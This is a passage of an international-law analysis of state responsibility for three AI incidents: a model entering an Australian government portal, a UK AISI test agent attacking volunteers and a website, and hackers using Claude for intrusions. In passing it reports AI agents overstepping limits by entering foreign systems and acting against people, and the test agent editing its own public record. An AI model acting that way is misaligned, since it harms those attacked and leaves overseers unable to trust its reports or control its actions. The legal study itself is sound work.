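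The public record is therefore too thin to decide whether the operation was an act of China. A payroll record showing that the hackers were intelligence officers would make the operation attributable to China, but the victims' governments would still have to prove that it was more than ordinary spying.

### Whether the United States answers for Anthropic's customers

Anthropic's own conduct was limited to offering the model, failing to stop the hackers at first, and then finding and removing them. None of this was an act of the United States. Selling access to a model is not an exercise of governmental authority, and there is no public evidence that American officials directed Anthropic's dealings with these customers. An American company's product made the hacking possible, but that alone does not mean the United States adopted the hacking as its own.

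Article 16 of the ILC Articles makes a state responsible for helping another state commit a wrongful act only if the assisting state knows the circumstances of that act. The United States could not be responsible under Article 16 if it did not know that an American company was giving the help. The *Corfu Channel* duty also requires knowledge, so the United States would not breach it merely because Claude was running on computers there.

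If Anthropic told American authorities during the ten days after it discovered the hacking, they knew about a live operation and might have had a duty to act. But Anthropic was already closing the accounts and warning the victims, which is roughly what a careful government would have ordered it to do. The United States may itself have been an injured state if the hackers broke into any American government agencies.

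The answer would change if American intelligence officers had asked Anthropic to leave the accounts open so they could watch the hackers. Suppose the hackers then stole files from a third country's foreign ministry. The theft would still not be an act of the United States, but the officers' decision to let it continue would be. Article 8 would also attribute Anthropic's conduct to the United States, because Anthropic would have kept the accounts open on the state's instructions. If the computers involved were in the United States and the harm was serious enough, the third country could complain that the United States had knowingly let American territory be used against it.

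This claim depends on the developer being able to cut the hackers off. Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher whom Hendrix also interviewed, notes that people can run an open model on their own machines without the developer's permission or observation. If the hackers had used such a model, its developer would have had no accounts to close and no logs to hand over. Once the attack began, the developer's home state could have done very little. Its failure, if any, would be letting the company release the model, and a duty to prevent that is much harder to find in existing law.

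### How the three results compare

| Incident | Is the conduct attributable to a state? | Is there a breach? | Fact that would change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model in the Australian portal | No, on the public facts | Doubtful even if it were attributable | An American agency asked for unpublished Australian data |
| AISI's test of Claude Mythos 5 | Yes, to the United Kingdom | None clearly established | The attack disabled another government's services |
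| Hackers using Claude | Unproven for China, and no for the United States | Doubtful if the hackers only spied | The hackers were Chinese intelligence officers, or American officials kept their accounts open |

In the Australian incident, a model run by a private company entered a foreign government's computers, the kind of event the law on sovereignty is meant to deal with. The British model, by contrast, was run by a government but acted against volunteers and a website, which that law hardly protects. If AISI's agent had entered the Australian portal, Australia could have attributed the intrusion to the United Kingdom immediately and would have had to argue only about the breach. If OpenAI had run the British test, there would probably be no claim against any state.

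Australia would benefit most from a treaty that required states to supervise private developers or take responsibility for their conduct. The people in the British test can already blame a state, so they need a rule that clearly forbids what it did. The hackers' victims would gain less from either change, because their main difficulty is proving who the hackers worked for.

In all three incidents, the parties whose conduct was at issue held most of the evidence. OpenAI found the Australian breach in its own records, AISI investigated its own test, and Anthropic reported on the misuse of its own product. Lowenstein warns that the records of such incidents are spread among parties with different interests in how people read them. In the British test, the agent had edited some of its own public record. Australia is considering a law that would require companies to report AI-related cyber incidents,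 and OpenAI and Anthropic have said they would welcome one. Such a law would give an injured government an earlier account of what happened and more time to find out whether officials were involved, but it would not make a developer's conduct attributable to any state.
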